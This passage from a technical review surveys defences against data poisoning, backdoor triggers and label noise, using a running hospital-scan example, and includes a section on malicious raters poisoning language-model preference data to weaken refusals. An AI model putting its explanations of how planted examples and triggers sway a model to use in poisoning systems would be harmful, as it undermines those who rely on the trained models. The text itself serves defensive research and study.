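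Other successors change how the models share the data. Bagging trains each model on an independent random sample, so its guarantees hold with high probability rather than with certainty. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses a fixed scheme to assign each example to several models, and obtains stronger certificates than simple partitioning does.

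*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if an accurate prediction needs at least n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n planted ones. If the hospital's diagnosis needs at least 40 scans, the limit is on the order of 250 planted scans. If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models need as few examples as possible to learn.

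The strongest certified results in these studies are:

| Source | Dataset | Attack | Size of attack | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | MNIST, ones and sevens | Added images, filter knows the true centres | About 3,900 | At least 93 per cent accuracy |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Dogs and fish | Added images, filter knows the true centres | 540 | At least 90 per cent accuracy |
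| Levine and Feizi | MNIST | Added or deleted images | 509 | 50 per cent accuracy |
| Levine and Feizi | CIFAR-10 | Added or deleted images | 9 | 50 per cent accuracy |
| Levine and Feizi | German traffic signs | Added or deleted images | 20 | 50 per cent accuracy |
| Levine and Feizi | MNIST, ones and sevens | Changed labels | 5,952 | 95.5 per cent accuracy |
| Levine and Feizi | MNIST | Changed labels | 645 | 50 per cent accuracy |
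| Levine and Feizi | CIFAR-10 | Changed labels | 392 | 50 per cent accuracy |
| Levine and Feizi | German traffic signs | Changed labels | 176 | 50 per cent accuracy |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Changed labels | Up to 26.5 per cent more than voting with 1,000 models | Median test image |

The hospital's attacker planted 0.5 per cent of the archive. Among the voting results for added images, only the MNIST figure exceeds that share, at 0.85 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent for traffic signs and 0.02 per cent for CIFAR-10. Medical scans are probably harder to classify than handwritten digits, so the hospital should not expect a vote of 176 to 74 on most of its patients.

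### Adding noise to the labels

Another way to limit an attacker's influence is to add enough random noise that a few deliberate changes hardly matter. A method that Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues published in 2020 in effect flips each training label at random with a fixed probability, trains a model, repeats this many times and returns the most common prediction.

A simple version of the argument uses two classes and a flip probability q below one half. Changing one original label alters the probability of any particular set of noisy labels by at most a factor of (1 − q)/q. Changing r labels therefore alters the probability of any prediction by at most

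[(1 − q)/q]ʳ.

Suppose q is 40 per cent and only 1 per cent of the models classify a patient as healthy. Nine changed labels can raise that share to at most 1.5⁹ × 1 per cent, or about 38 per cent, so the majority prediction is still "diseased". Ten could raise it to about 58 per cent, which would change the majority prediction to "healthy".

Protecting against 50 changed labels in the same way would require a flip probability of about 48 per cent. By Angluin and Laird's formula, learning from labels that noisy takes more than 600 times as many scans as learning from correct ones. Tighter calculations need less noise for the same guarantee. Rosenfeld and colleagues restricted the method to linear models, whose average vote they could calculate without training thousands of them. Levine and Feizi report that this certified the median CIFAR-10 image against 175 changed labels, fewer than half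 as many as their own method did.

Adding noise to the training images can provide a guarantee against attackers who alter pixels. An early method of this kind could tolerate only a limited total change across the whole training set. Levine and Feizi report that its largest certificate for 13,007 images of digits covered a total change equivalent to two pixels.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines random sampling of the training data with noise in the images, the labels and the new case. Its certificates can set separate limits on the number of altered examples and on the size of the changes to each image, each label and the new case. This suits a backdoor with a faint trigger, where the attacker alters a few training scans slightly and later adds the same mark to a patient's scan. The guarantee covers an attacker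 who alters existing scans but not one who adds or deletes them, so it would need adapting to the hospital's situation.

### Differential privacy as a defence

Researchers developed differential privacy to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. A learner is differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^λ, where λ is a small number. Planting t examples therefore changes that probability by at most a factor of e^(tλ).

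Suppose a private learner trained on the clean archive has a 1 per cent chance of misdiagnosing a certain patient. If λ is 0.01, 50 planted scans can raise that to at most 1.65 per cent. If λ is 0.1, the bound is 148 times the original probability, which is too high to be useful. Many private learners also allow a small probability that the bound fails.

Rose and Oprea trace this approach from Yuzhe Ma and colleagues' 2019 guarantees about overall accuracy to later work on individual predictions. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes the resulting guarantees as statistical and available only in limited settings.

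The same limit applies to genuine scans, so the model can't learn to recognise the rare tumour from the archive's 40 examples. With λ at 0.01, those examples can change the probability of a correct diagnosis by a factor of at most 1.49. If a model trained without them would find the tumour 10 per cent of the time, a model trained with them would find it at most 15 per cent of the time.

### Following every possible attack through training

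A certificate can also come from ordinary training, without votes or added noise. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates, at each training step, a range for each weight that contains every value an attacker within the limit could have produced. If all the models in those ranges give the same answer for a patient, no attack within the limit could have changed that answer.

In the simplified detector described earlier, with its other weights fixed, each planted scan moves the weight v by at most 0.1, so fifty of them can move it by at most 5 in one pass through the archive. If the rest of a marked scan scores above 5, the detector will still classify the scan as diseased.

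In a real network, the ranges grow much faster because uncertainty about one weight makes the next gradient uncertain even for clean examples, which widens the ranges for other weights. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that a method of this kind can lose all useful guarantees within a few training steps, especially with more than two classes, and that researchers have tested it only on small networks. *Abstract Gradient Training* suggests combining such bounds with voting, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried this with finite networks.

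Exact answers require much more computation. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* expresses an unmodified training procedure and the possible attacks on it as one optimisation problem. The method is complete as well as sound, so if it finds no certificate, an attack exists. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that an earlier exact method, which also used mixed-integer programming, was practical for only a few hundred training examples.

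*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding the exact number of changes a single prediction can withstand is NP-complete even for linear classifiers. The paper therefore calculates a lower bound by partitioning the data and an upper bound by searching for a successful attack.

### Predictions that come with a tolerance

Balcan and colleagues set out to guarantee that a prediction is correct, not merely unchanged by the planted examples. Their robustly-reliable learner gives a prediction and a tolerance η for each input. The prediction is certain to be correct if the class of models contains a perfect one and at most a share η of the training data is corrupt.

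The learner compares how well each possible diagnosis fits the archive. Suppose the best model that classifies this patient as diseased fails to match 540 of the 10,050 labels, while the best model that classifies the patient as healthy fails to match 700. If the patient were healthy, the perfect model would fail to match at least 700 labels, and all of those would have to be corrupt. So the patient has the disease if at most 699 labels are corrupt, a tolerance of about 7 per cent.

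The archive contains 550 mislabelled or planted scans, so the guarantee holds only if every model that gives the other diagnosis disagrees with at least 551 labels. If the radiologists had made no mistakes, 51 disagreements would have been enough.

The hospital can run the comparison with an ordinary training algorithm by adding 10,051 copies of the patient's scan to the archive. It trains once with every copy labelled "diseased" and once with every copy labelled "healthy". The copies outnumber the archive, so in each run the model with the fewest errors must give the patient the label on the copies. This requires two full training runs per patient and an algorithm that reliably finds the model with the fewest errors.

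Balcan and colleagues proved that no learner with the same guarantee can cover more patients. If a model disagrees with the perfect one about a given patient, but about no more than a fraction 2η of the training scans, an attacker can change the labels of half the scans on which they disagree. Both models then fit the data equally well, as in Kearns and Li's proof.

How many patients this leaves without a guarantee depends on the models. For linear classifiers with data spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the uncovered share is at most

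π√d(2η + ε),

where ε is a small sampling error. With 1 per cent of the data corrupt, ε at 0.1 per cent and nine measurements per patient, the learner covers more than 80 per cent of patients. With 100 measurements, the formula guarantees only 34 per cent, and beyond about 230 it guarantees nothing.

Balcan and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm for learning linear classifiers when the data follow a bell curve or a similar distribution. It assumes the attacker can replace only randomly selected examples, as in Valiant's malicious noise model.

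The approach fails for a neural network that can memorise its training data. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) points out that the learner must decline to answer if two models fit the training data perfectly but disagree about a new case. A class of models flexible enough to fit any labels contains such a pair for every new case, so the learner would always decline. The paper proposes a modified guarantee that still gives useful answers for very flexible classes.

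### When no model is perfect

The guarantee so far assumes that some model in the class would make no errors on uncorrupted data, but real scans include cases that no available model classifies correctly. Balcan and colleagues extend their learner to such data by letting the hospital specify ν, the error rate it expects from a good model on the archive before the attack. The learner then assigns a tolerance of η to a diagnosis only if every model that disagrees with at most a share η + ν of the labels gives that diagnosis.

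The hospital could treat the radiologists' 500 mistakes in this way, with ν at 5 per cent and η at 0.5 per cent, but the guarantee becomes weaker. If the attack stays within the tolerance, the diagnosis matches that of every model with an error rate of at most ν on the archive before the attack. That diagnosis can still be wrong if all those models are wrong about this patient, which could happen with a kind of lesion that the radiologists usually miss.

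An attacker who knows the target can do particular harm where the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a group of patients have identical-looking scans and half of them have the disease. Any fixed answer is wrong for half the group, so an error of 50 per cent is unavoidable. An attacker who knows one patient's true condition can plant a few scans that tip the majority towards the wrong answer for that patient. Because the attacker can do this for whichever patient they choose, the error under attack is close to 100 per cent, twice the unavoidable error.

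*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) proves a general version of this result. For any deterministic learner, one that always produces the same model from the same data, there is a distribution on which the error under attack is at least about twice that of the best model, plus an amount that grows with the attacker's share of the data. As in the replacement attacks described earlier, controlling on the order of 100 of the hospital's 10,000 scans would be enough.

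Partition voting's certificates still hold, even though its models are deterministic. On evenly balanced cases the votes would be close, so few of those predictions would be certified. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) contrasts this with data that some model fits perfectly, where deterministic learners can achieve the best possible error under attack. It also examines what learners can gain from randomness when no model is perfect.

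## Training methods that address errors and manipulation together

Most of the defences described so far assume only one kind of bad data. A method that handles mistakes and attacks together has to start from a scan with a label to which the model assigns a low probability, which could result from either.

### Three reasons for a bad fit

The hospital can change a badly fitted scan's label to the model's prediction, remove the scan or leave it alone. The effect of each choice depends on whether the scan is misread, planted or rare:

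| Cause of the bad fit | Change the label | Remove the scan | Keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread scan | Corrects the mistake | Wastes a usable image | Teaches the mistake |
| Planted scan, wrong label | Disarms it | Disarms it | Helps the attacker |
| Planted scan, correct label | Creates a wrong label | Disarms it | Helps the attacker |
| Rare case, correct label | Creates a wrong label | Loses scarce evidence | Teaches the rare case |

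Suppose the 100 scans that a model fits worst consist of 60 that were misread, 20 that an attacker planted with wrong labels, and 20 of the archive's 40 rare tumours, which are labelled correctly. Changing every label corrects 80 of them but marks half of the rare tumours as healthy. Removing all 100 scans gets rid of these planted ones but also discards 60 genuine images and the 20 rare tumours. Keeping all 100 unchanged preserves the tumours but leaves 80 wrong labels in the training data.

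Comparing a scan with similar ones gives some further evidence of whether it is mislabelled or just rare. A misread scan of a common disease resembles many correctly labelled scans, while a scan of a rare tumour resembles few. But an attacker can make planted scans resemble either kind.

### Networks that fit every mistake

A network that memorises wrong labels can still do well on new patients, as long as each wrong label affects only a small region around its own scan. But Amartya Sanyal and colleagues showed in *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?* (2020) that such a network can be easy to fool with an evasion attack, in which someone slightly alters a scan while the model is in use.

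In a simplified version of the argument, the hospital's 10,000 scans fall into 100 groups of 100. Within a group, an attacker can turn any scan into any other by a change too faint to notice. If 5 per cent of labels are wrong at random, the chance that a group contains no mislabelled scan is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. In nearly every group, the attacker can therefore alter a new patient's scan to match a mislabelled one, and the network will repeat the memorised mistake. With only ten scans per group, the attack would work in about 40 per cent of groups. Adding data with the same error rate therefore makes a network that memorises its training labels easier to fool, even if its accuracy on unaltered scans improves.

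Real scans differ in thousands of pixels, so groups of scans this close together would be much smaller. With 100,000 such groups, the 500 mistakes would fall in at most 0.5 per cent of them. Daniel Paleka and Sanyal, in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (2022), extended the theory to any distribution of data and showed that a learning algorithm's bias towards certain kinds of function can amplify the effect.

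They also proved that uniformly random mistakes create nearly as much of this vulnerability as the worst poisoning at the same rate. Random mistakes already reach most groups, so a poisoner gains little by choosing where to put errors. Typical human mistakes do less harm, according to their theory and experiments. The radiologists' errors illustrate a likely reason: 225 of the 300 missed cases are early lesions, so they endanger fewer kinds of patient.

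Sanyal and colleagues found that removing wrong labels was not enough to make networks resist altered inputs.

The size of the network may matter too. *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Mianjy and Arora, 2021) analyses networks with a single hidden layer. Its guarantee holds only if the layer's width is between a lower limit and an upper limit that depends on the data. Standard theory for clean data has only the lower limit. The upper limit does not prove that wider networks fail, because a better proof might remove it. The paper's experiments are more direct evidence, because accuracy on clean test cases rose with width and then fell when the training data was poisoned. It is unclear how far this applies to larger designs, since the larger language models in the 250-document experiment were about as easy to poison as the smaller ones.

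### The price of treating every bad example alike

Wang and colleagues also give a bound that covers mistakes and attacks in the same terms. Whatever is wrong with an example, it disturbs the gradient that the learner uses at that step. For a convex loss and T steps, the average of the models along the way has an expected loss that exceeds the best possible by at most

5D(G + B)/√T + 2D × (sum of the disturbances)/T.

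Here D limits the size of the weights, G the size of honest gradients and B the size of any one disturbance.

For one pass through the hospital's 10,050 scans, the first term is about 0.05D(G + B). The second term is at most 0.01DB for the 50 planted scans alone and at most 0.11DB for all 550 bad scans. Collecting more scans shrinks the first term, but the second shrinks only if bad scans become a smaller share of the archive.

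Angluin and Laird showed that random mistakes do not impose such a floor, because their effects average out. This bound does not account for this averaging, because it allows every disturbance to be as harmful as possible. A hospital that relied on it would therefore treat its radiologists' errors as if they came from 500 more attackers.

### When one defence undermines the other

Defences built for one kind of corruption can fail badly when both are present. As described earlier, loss correction can help an attacker, and partition voting can make the radiologists' mistakes more harmful. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured such failures in *Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions*. They slightly altered the training images with one of seven published poisoning methods, changed many of the labels, and tested the trained networks on clean images.

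Adversarial training is a defence that repeatedly alters images to mislead the current model and trains the model to give the original label anyway. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 60 per cent of labels changed at random, it beat ordinary training against all seven attacks. When the wrong labels depended on the content of each image, it did worse than ordinary training against four of the seven, and its accuracy never exceeded 23.4 per cent.

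The pattern of the wrong labels probably explains the difference. Image-dependent noise gave 27,634 of the 50,000 images the same label, although each class actually had only 5,000. Adversarial training teaches the network to apply each image's label to everything close to that image. Correctly labelled neighbours counteract a wrong label, but if the neighbours share the mistake, the training reinforces it.

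DivideMix, which replaces labels it classifies as wrong, had the opposite weakness. One attack added the same random pattern to every image in a class. With 60 per cent random label noise, DivideMix scored 13.2 per cent against this attack, while ordinary cross-entropy training scored 39.9 per cent. The added pattern is easy to learn, so DivideMix may have treated labels that matched the pattern as correct, but the clean test images did not contain it.

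### Liu's filter for arbitrary label changes

A training method can limit the combined effect of bad examples instead of identifying each one. *Robust Learning of Deep Neural Networks Under Data Corruption* (Liu, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Michigan State University, applies this idea to labels and recorded quantities that an adversary has changed in any way. The adversary may know the data and the algorithm but cannot alter the inputs.

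This restriction simplifies the problem. An example's gradient is the product of two parts: how the network's output responds to its weights, and how the loss responds to the output. The label affects only the second part, which is a short list of numbers even in a network with millions of weights. In each batch, the learner

1. computes the length of this second part for every example,
2. drops the share ε with the greatest length, where ε is the assumed corruption rate,
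3. averages the full gradients of the rest and takes a step.

If the batch contains no more than a share ε of bad examples, a bad one can survive only if the filter drops a good one with a length at least as great. No surviving bad example can therefore exceed the largest good one, whose length is k. If C limits the first part of the gradient, the average is wrong by at most

4εCk.

SEVER's bound grows with √ε, but SEVER also handles altered inputs. At 5.5 per cent corruption, ε is 0.055 and √ε is 0.23, although SEVER's bound and Liu's have different constants. Liu's method also needs much less computation, because it does not analyse a table of complete gradients.

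The guarantee is most useful for models that predict a quantity. If an attacker changes a recorded drug dose from 10 to 10,000, its effect on the gradient grows too, and the filter removes it. In a two-class detector trained with cross-entropy, changing a label shifts the second part by exactly 1. Ordinary averaging is then wrong by at most εC, so the filter's bound is better only when k is below one quarter. A k that low means the model already fits every correctly labelled scan well.

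With two classes, the length is one minus the probability the model gives to the recorded label. The filter therefore ranks scans in the same order as small-loss selection, and it would drop the rare tumours before the model had learned to recognise them.

Liu tested the method on photographs of faces with 10 to 40 per cent of the target quantities corrupted, and on CIFAR images with up to 70 per cent of labels changed at random or 45 per cent changed to one specific other class. The thesis reports that the method stayed robust across these patterns of corruption. However, the theory guarantees only that training reaches a point where the true average gradient is small, and Liu hypothesises that this leads to better predictions.

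### Turning a backdoor into a labelling mistake

The same thesis extends label-noise methods to backdoors. A planted scan with a corner mark has both a slightly altered image and a wrong label. If training can make the model ignore the mark, only the wrong label remains, and existing label-noise methods can handle it.

Liu assumes that the trigger has a size of at most τ and trains the model to minimise its loss under the worst change of that size to each image. The learner has only the poisoned images, but they differ from the originals in a share ε of cases, and by at most τ. If a change of size 1 to the image can alter the loss by at most L, using the poisoned images instead of the originals changes the average loss by no more than

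ετL.

Training alternates between two steps. The first searches for the small change to each image that most increases the loss. The second updates the model on the changed images, using any method that tolerates wrong labels, such as one that favours low-loss examples.

The simplified detector described earlier shows why this can work. Without a defence, the 50 planted scans drive down v, the weight for the corner mark. If the search is allowed to add the mark, it adds it to genuine diseased scans as soon as v becomes negative, because doing so raises the loss. About 1,700 correctly labelled diseased scans then push v back up against the 50 planted ones. The mark loses its effect, and each planted scan then simply shows an obvious tumour with the label "healthy", which a label-noise method has a good chance of rejecting.

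The defence works only if the trigger is small by the chosen measure. In one of Liu's tests, the trigger was a three-by-three-pixel black-and-white checkerboard. It covers little of the image but can change a pixel from black to white, so a search limited to faint changes would never produce it. The other trigger was a fixed noise pattern blended into the whole image at 10 per cent strength.

The theory also requires that correct labels outnumber wrong ones in each class and that the label-noise method works at that error rate. Liu reports improved robustness with up to 45 per cent of the training data corrupted, far more than most backdoor defences are meant to handle. The argument does not cover clean-label backdoors, because their labels are correct once the trigger is removed.

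### ERAT: altered images and wrong labels in the same run

Zhang and colleagues combined the same two ingredients in a method called ERAT and tested it with separate corruption of images and labels. It works as follows:

1. Train briefly on all the images and their recorded labels.
2. Score each image by the squared distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the recorded label. Count how many images score no worse than average.
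3. Divide that number almost equally among the classes, and keep the labels of the best-scoring images in each class. Remove all the other labels.
4. For each batch, pick one of two kinds of alteration at random. One limits the change to any pixel to 8 of 255 brightness levels, and the other limits the total change. Search for the alteration that most changes the model's output.
5. Train the model to give the kept label to both the original and the altered image. For an image without a label, train it to match its own prediction on a lightly edited copy of the original. Then return to step 2.

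The score in step 2 is higher, marking an example as more suspicious, when the model confidently favours another class than when it is uncertain. If the recorded label has a probability of 40 per cent, the score is 0.72 when the remaining 60 per cent all goes to one other class, and 0.54 when two classes share it equally. Cross-entropy gives the same loss in both cases.

The table shows the range of accuracy across the seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with 60 per cent of labels wrong:

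| Training method | Random label noise | Image-dependent label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.9 to 39.9 | 9.2 to 33.3 |
| Adversarial training | 28.8 to 66.0 | 10.0 to 23.4 |
| DivideMix | 13.2 to 71.0 | 11.1 to 52.2 |
| ERAT without adversarial training | 11.9 to 81.3 | 10.5 to 85.3 |
| ERAT without label selection | 8.5 to 73.3 | 12.1 to 22.4 |
| MSPL, told the type of corruption | 71.6 to 82.4 | 61.8 to 90.7 |
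| ERAT | 82.3 to 86.4 | 69.9 to 89.2 |

Removing either half of ERAT left it vulnerable to some of the attacks. Across three datasets, three kinds of label noise and seven attacks, ERAT had the highest accuracy in 48 of 63 combinations. MSPL, an earlier method from the same group, was the most accurate in most of the rest, but using it requires knowing the kind of corruption in advance. On clean CIFAR-10, ERAT's accuracy was 93.8 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for training with cross-entropy.

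ERAT's training did rely on some advance knowledge of the attacks, because the alterations it used had the same limits. When Zhang and colleagues trained ERAT only on alterations with a per-pixel limit, its accuracy against one attack with a limit on total change fell from 86.2 to 18.2 per cent. A visible corner mark changes a few pixels by much more than 8 brightness levels, so ERAT might not protect the hospital from its attacker.

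Step 3 is also better suited to the test data than to the hospital's scans. Each of the three test datasets has the same number of images in every class, whereas only 1,900 of the hospital's 10,050 scans are labelled "diseased". If 9,000 scans scored no worse than average, ERAT would try to select nearly 4,500 from each class. It would therefore keep all 1,900 scans labelled "diseased", including the 200 healthy ones that the radiologists mislabelled.

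Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they corrupted images and labels independently. In a backdoor attack, the two corruptions coincide, because the attacker mislabels exactly the images that carry the mark.

### rSDNet: one loss for both

ERAT took about 17.8 hours to train on CIFAR-10. A single loss function that tolerated both kinds of corruption would be simpler and cheaper. Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, propose a family of losses with two settings, β and λ. If u is the probability given to the recorded label, the loss is, apart from a constant,

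(1/A) × (sum of p^(1+β) over all classes) − [(1 + β)/(AB)] × u^B,

where p is the probability given to each class, A = 1 + λ(1 − β) and B = β − λ(1 − β).

When β is 0, the first sum is always 1, and the loss is a constant multiple of generalised cross-entropy with q = −λ. When λ is −1, B is 1, so labels that seem unlikely get no extra influence, as with mean absolute error. The first sum then discourages extreme confidence.

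Jana and Ghosh prove that uniform label noise can raise the minimum expected loss by only a limited amount. With ten classes, 40 per cent noise, β = 0.1 and λ = −1, their formula limits the increase to about 1.65, while the losses for a fully confident right answer and a fully confident wrong one differ by 11. This bound does not cover the radiologists' mistakes, because they are not uniform.

The theory for altered inputs covers only an infinitesimal share of unusual inputs whose labels still follow the true probabilities, so it gives no upper limit on the damage 50 planted scans could do.

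Results on label noise were encouraging but uneven. On CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent uniform noise, the loss with β = 0.05 and λ = −1 scored 53.9 per cent, compared with 46.8 per cent for generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.7. The same settings scored only 36.9 per cent with 10 per cent noise. Raising β to 0.1 gave steadier scores of 62.2 per cent with 10 per cent noise and 51.0 per cent with 40 per cent noise.

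For manipulation, Jana and Ghosh used training sets made up entirely of altered MNIST digits with correct labels. They created the alterations with four standard evasion attacks on a separate small network. Two of them, FGSM and PGD, change each image within a fixed limit, FGSM in one step and PGD in many. Setting these results beside the separate runs with label noise reveals a conflict. The figures are accuracy on clean test digits:

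| Loss | 50 per cent wrong labels | Trained on FGSM images | Trained on PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| rSDNet, β = 0.1, λ = −1 | 94.1 | 90.8 | 58.2 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 95.1 | 90.9 | 59.9 |
| rSDNet, β = 0.3, λ = 0 | 53.3 | 91.2 | 64.4 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 56.6 | 90.9 | 67.3 |

The two losses that performed best with wrong labels performed worst after training on PGD images, where plain cross-entropy scored 65.2. One possible reason is that labels the model rates as unlikely are usually wrong in the label-noise test, so giving them less weight helps, whereas in the PGD test they are always correct and the same discount discards useful evidence. Jana and Ghosh recommend β up to 0.1 and λ between −1 and −0.5, which favours resistance to label noise.

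A third attack, by Carlini and Wagner, was a poor test of the losses. For each loss, accuracy was the same on clean and altered test digits to four decimal places, so the attack probably changed the images very little.

### What the tests covered

| Method | Manipulation tested | Separate label noise in the same run | Attacker adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's gradient filter | Changed labels or recorded quantities, inputs intact | Not applicable | Allowed in the theory, but the tests used preset patterns |
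| Liu's backdoor defence | Training images with a trigger and a wrong label | No, the attack model leaves all other labels correct | No, two standard triggers |
| ERAT | Slightly altered training images | Yes, 40 or 60 per cent wrong labels | No, published attacks |
| rSDNet | Altered training images, then clean and similarly altered test images | No, separate runs | No, attacks aimed at another network |

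None of these tests matches the hospital's situation, where honest mistakes and a backdoor occur together and the attacker may know the defence. ERAT comes closest to testing mistakes and a backdoor together, but its attacks degrade the whole model instead of planting a hidden behaviour.

### Careless and malicious raters of language models

Developers of language models face a similar mixture of errors and manipulation in preference data. A rater sees two answers and picks the better one, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that raters prefer. Some raters choose carelessly, and others may want to promote a product or weaken the model's refusals.

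Sayak Ray Chowdhury, Anush Kini and Nagarajan Natarajan adapted loss correction to careless raters in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). Xingyu Zhou, Yulian Wu and Francesco Orabona added an adversary in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025). In their model, the random errors come from a privacy measure that flips some of the raters' choices, but careless raters with a known error rate have the same mathematical effect. They proved that, for linear models, an adversary who acts after the random flips is harder to resist than one who acts before.

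A single pair of answers, A and B, is enough to see why. Let p be the share of honest raters who prefer A, and let each choice flip with probability q. Without an adversary, the expected share of recorded choices for A is q + (1 − 2q)p, which has the same form as Angluin and Laird's identity. The developer can therefore estimate p as

(recorded share − q)/(1 − 2q).

An adversary who controls a share α of the recorded choices can move the recorded share by up to α, and the correction divides that shift by 1 − 2q. By Hoeffding's inequality, with n comparisons and probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is wrong by at most

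[α + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))]/(1 − 2q).

Suppose q is 20 per cent, α is 3 per cent and there are 10,000 comparisons. With 95 per cent confidence, the error is at most 7.3 percentage points, of which 5 are due to the adversary and 2.3 to chance. More comparisons reduce only the part due to chance. If the random flips also applied to the adversary's choices, they would weaken the adversary's effect by the same factor by which the correction later increases it, so the adversary would account for only about 3 points.

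Malicious raters are probably the harder kind, because they have no reason to click carelessly. If q were 40 per cent and α 10 per cent, they could move the estimate by 50 points, enough to reverse almost any preference. The correction also depends on knowing q, which cannot be estimated from the choices on one pair of answers, because careless clicks look the same as honest disagreement.

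## Using a small trusted set and records of where data came from

The developer could find out how often raters click carelessly by mixing in some pairs whose better answer is already known. If raters pick the wrong answer in 20 of 100 such pairs, q is about 20 per cent. The developer could not learn this from ordinary comparisons alone, however many there were. The known pairs are a trusted set, a small group of examples whose labels and origin someone has checked.

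### Breaking a tie

In Kearns and Li's impossibility proof, correct and wrong labels for one image are equally common, so two explanations fit the data equally well, however large the archive is. One reliable check of that image would establish which explanation is correct. The conflicting labels identify the image, so the hospital would not have to find it by chance.

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied learning when most of the data may be bad. In their semi-verified model, a fraction of the data is real and the rest is arbitrary, but the learner also has a few verified examples. If half the data is real, an attacker can fill the other half with data of the same shape but a different average, and the learner can't tell from the unverified data which half is real. If only 20 per cent is real, the attacker can make four such fakes. The learner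 can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of them close to the truth, and use the verified examples to choose among them.

Choosing from a list takes far fewer examples than learning from scratch. If one candidate is perfect, the formula for clean labels given earlier, (1/ε) ln(N/δ), applies with N as the length of the list. For five candidates, a 10 per cent error target and 99 per cent confidence, 63 checked scans are enough. A network with millions of weights can represent so many models that, by the same formula, it would need hundreds of millions of scans.

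For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues proved that a list of about 1/r candidates is enough. Ignoring constants, the best candidate lies within

σ√(log(2/r)/r)

of the true mean, where σ² limits the variance of the real data in any direction. With r at 20 per cent, that is about 3.4 standard deviations, however many measurements each example has, compared with about 100 for a typical honest example with 10,000 measurements.

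Their algorithm first gives every example its own copy of the model's parameters and requires all the copies to lie within one small ellipse. A planted example can then affect the genuine ones only by changing the shape of the ellipse, and the algorithm removes examples that change it too much.

These guarantees are of limited use to the hospital. For a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, the general bound is too loose to rule out a model that gives every patient a 50 per cent chance of disease. The guaranteed error also does not fall to zero as the share of bad data does, so the filters described earlier have better guarantees when only 0.5 per cent of the data is planted. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that an inaccurate list leads to an inaccurate final choice, and that the best achievable accuracy in the semi-verified model is still an open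 question.

### Auditing 200 scans

The simplest way for the hospital to build a trusted set is to draw 200 scans at random and have specialists establish the correct label for each. At three minutes per scan, this takes ten hours. The expected contents are:

| Kind of scan | In the archive | Expected in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 2,000 | 40 |
| Diseased, marked healthy by mistake | 300 | 6 |
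| Healthy, marked diseased by mistake | 200 | 4 |
| Rare tumour | 40 | 0.8 |
| Planted | 50 | 1 |

The audit should therefore find about ten of the radiologists' mistakes. Six misses among 40 diseased scans give an estimated miss rate of 15 per cent, with a standard error of

√(0.15 × 0.85/40),

or 5.6 percentage points. The false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent comes from about 160 healthy scans and has a standard error of only 1.2 points. Reducing the first figure to 2 points would take an audit of about 1,600 scans.

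Even the rough estimate is useful for loss correction. With the true rates, the corrected model calls a group diseased once 43.75 per cent of its labels are "diseased". If the hospital put the miss rate at 9 or 21 per cent instead of 15, that threshold would move by only 3 points, which matters only for groups whose labels are almost evenly split.

The audit says much less about the attacker. The chance that it includes at least one planted scan is

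1 − (1 − 50/10,050)²⁰⁰,

or about 63 per cent, and raising that to 95 per cent would take nearly 600 scans. The auditor must then recognise the planted scan. If it has the wrong label, it looks like an eleventh mistake, and if its label is correct, there may be nothing to notice. Even an auditor who could recognise every planted scan and found none could not rule out an attack, because an archive with 150 of them would still produce that result about 5 per cent of the time. The audit also has a 45 per cent chance of including no rare tumours at all.

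### Gold loss correction

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, found a more efficient way to estimate the transition matrix (the table of labelling error rates) from a small trusted set. Their method, gold loss correction, works as follows:

1. Train a network on the untrusted examples, so that it learns to predict the label that annotators would record.
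2. Run it on the trusted examples of each true class and average its predicted probabilities. Each average becomes a row of the matrix.
3. Train a new network on all the data, using forward correction with this matrix for the untrusted examples and the ordinary loss for the trusted ones.

Suppose the audit's 40 diseased scans include ten early lesions, and the hospital leaves all audited scans out of step 1. The first network should give the early lesions a 55 per cent chance of being recorded as diseased and the other 30 scans a 95 per cent chance. The average is 85 per cent, which gives the correct miss rate of 15 per cent. If the network's probabilities are accurate, the standard error is about 2.7 points, half that of counting the six misses. The error is smaller because the estimate no longer depends on which scans the radiologists misread.

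Averaging the probabilities matters because if the hospital instead counted the network's most likely label for each scan, all 40 would be "diseased" and the miss rate would appear to be zero. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this alternative and found it strongly biased, though it came second overall.

The comparison of methods covered 11 noise levels from 0 to 100 per cent. The table shows roughly the average error over those levels when 5 per cent of the training data was trusted. With "consistent" noise, all mislabelled examples from a given class get the same wrong label.

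| Data and noise | No correction | Trusted examples only | Forward correction, estimated matrix | Gold loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 31.9 | 39.6 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
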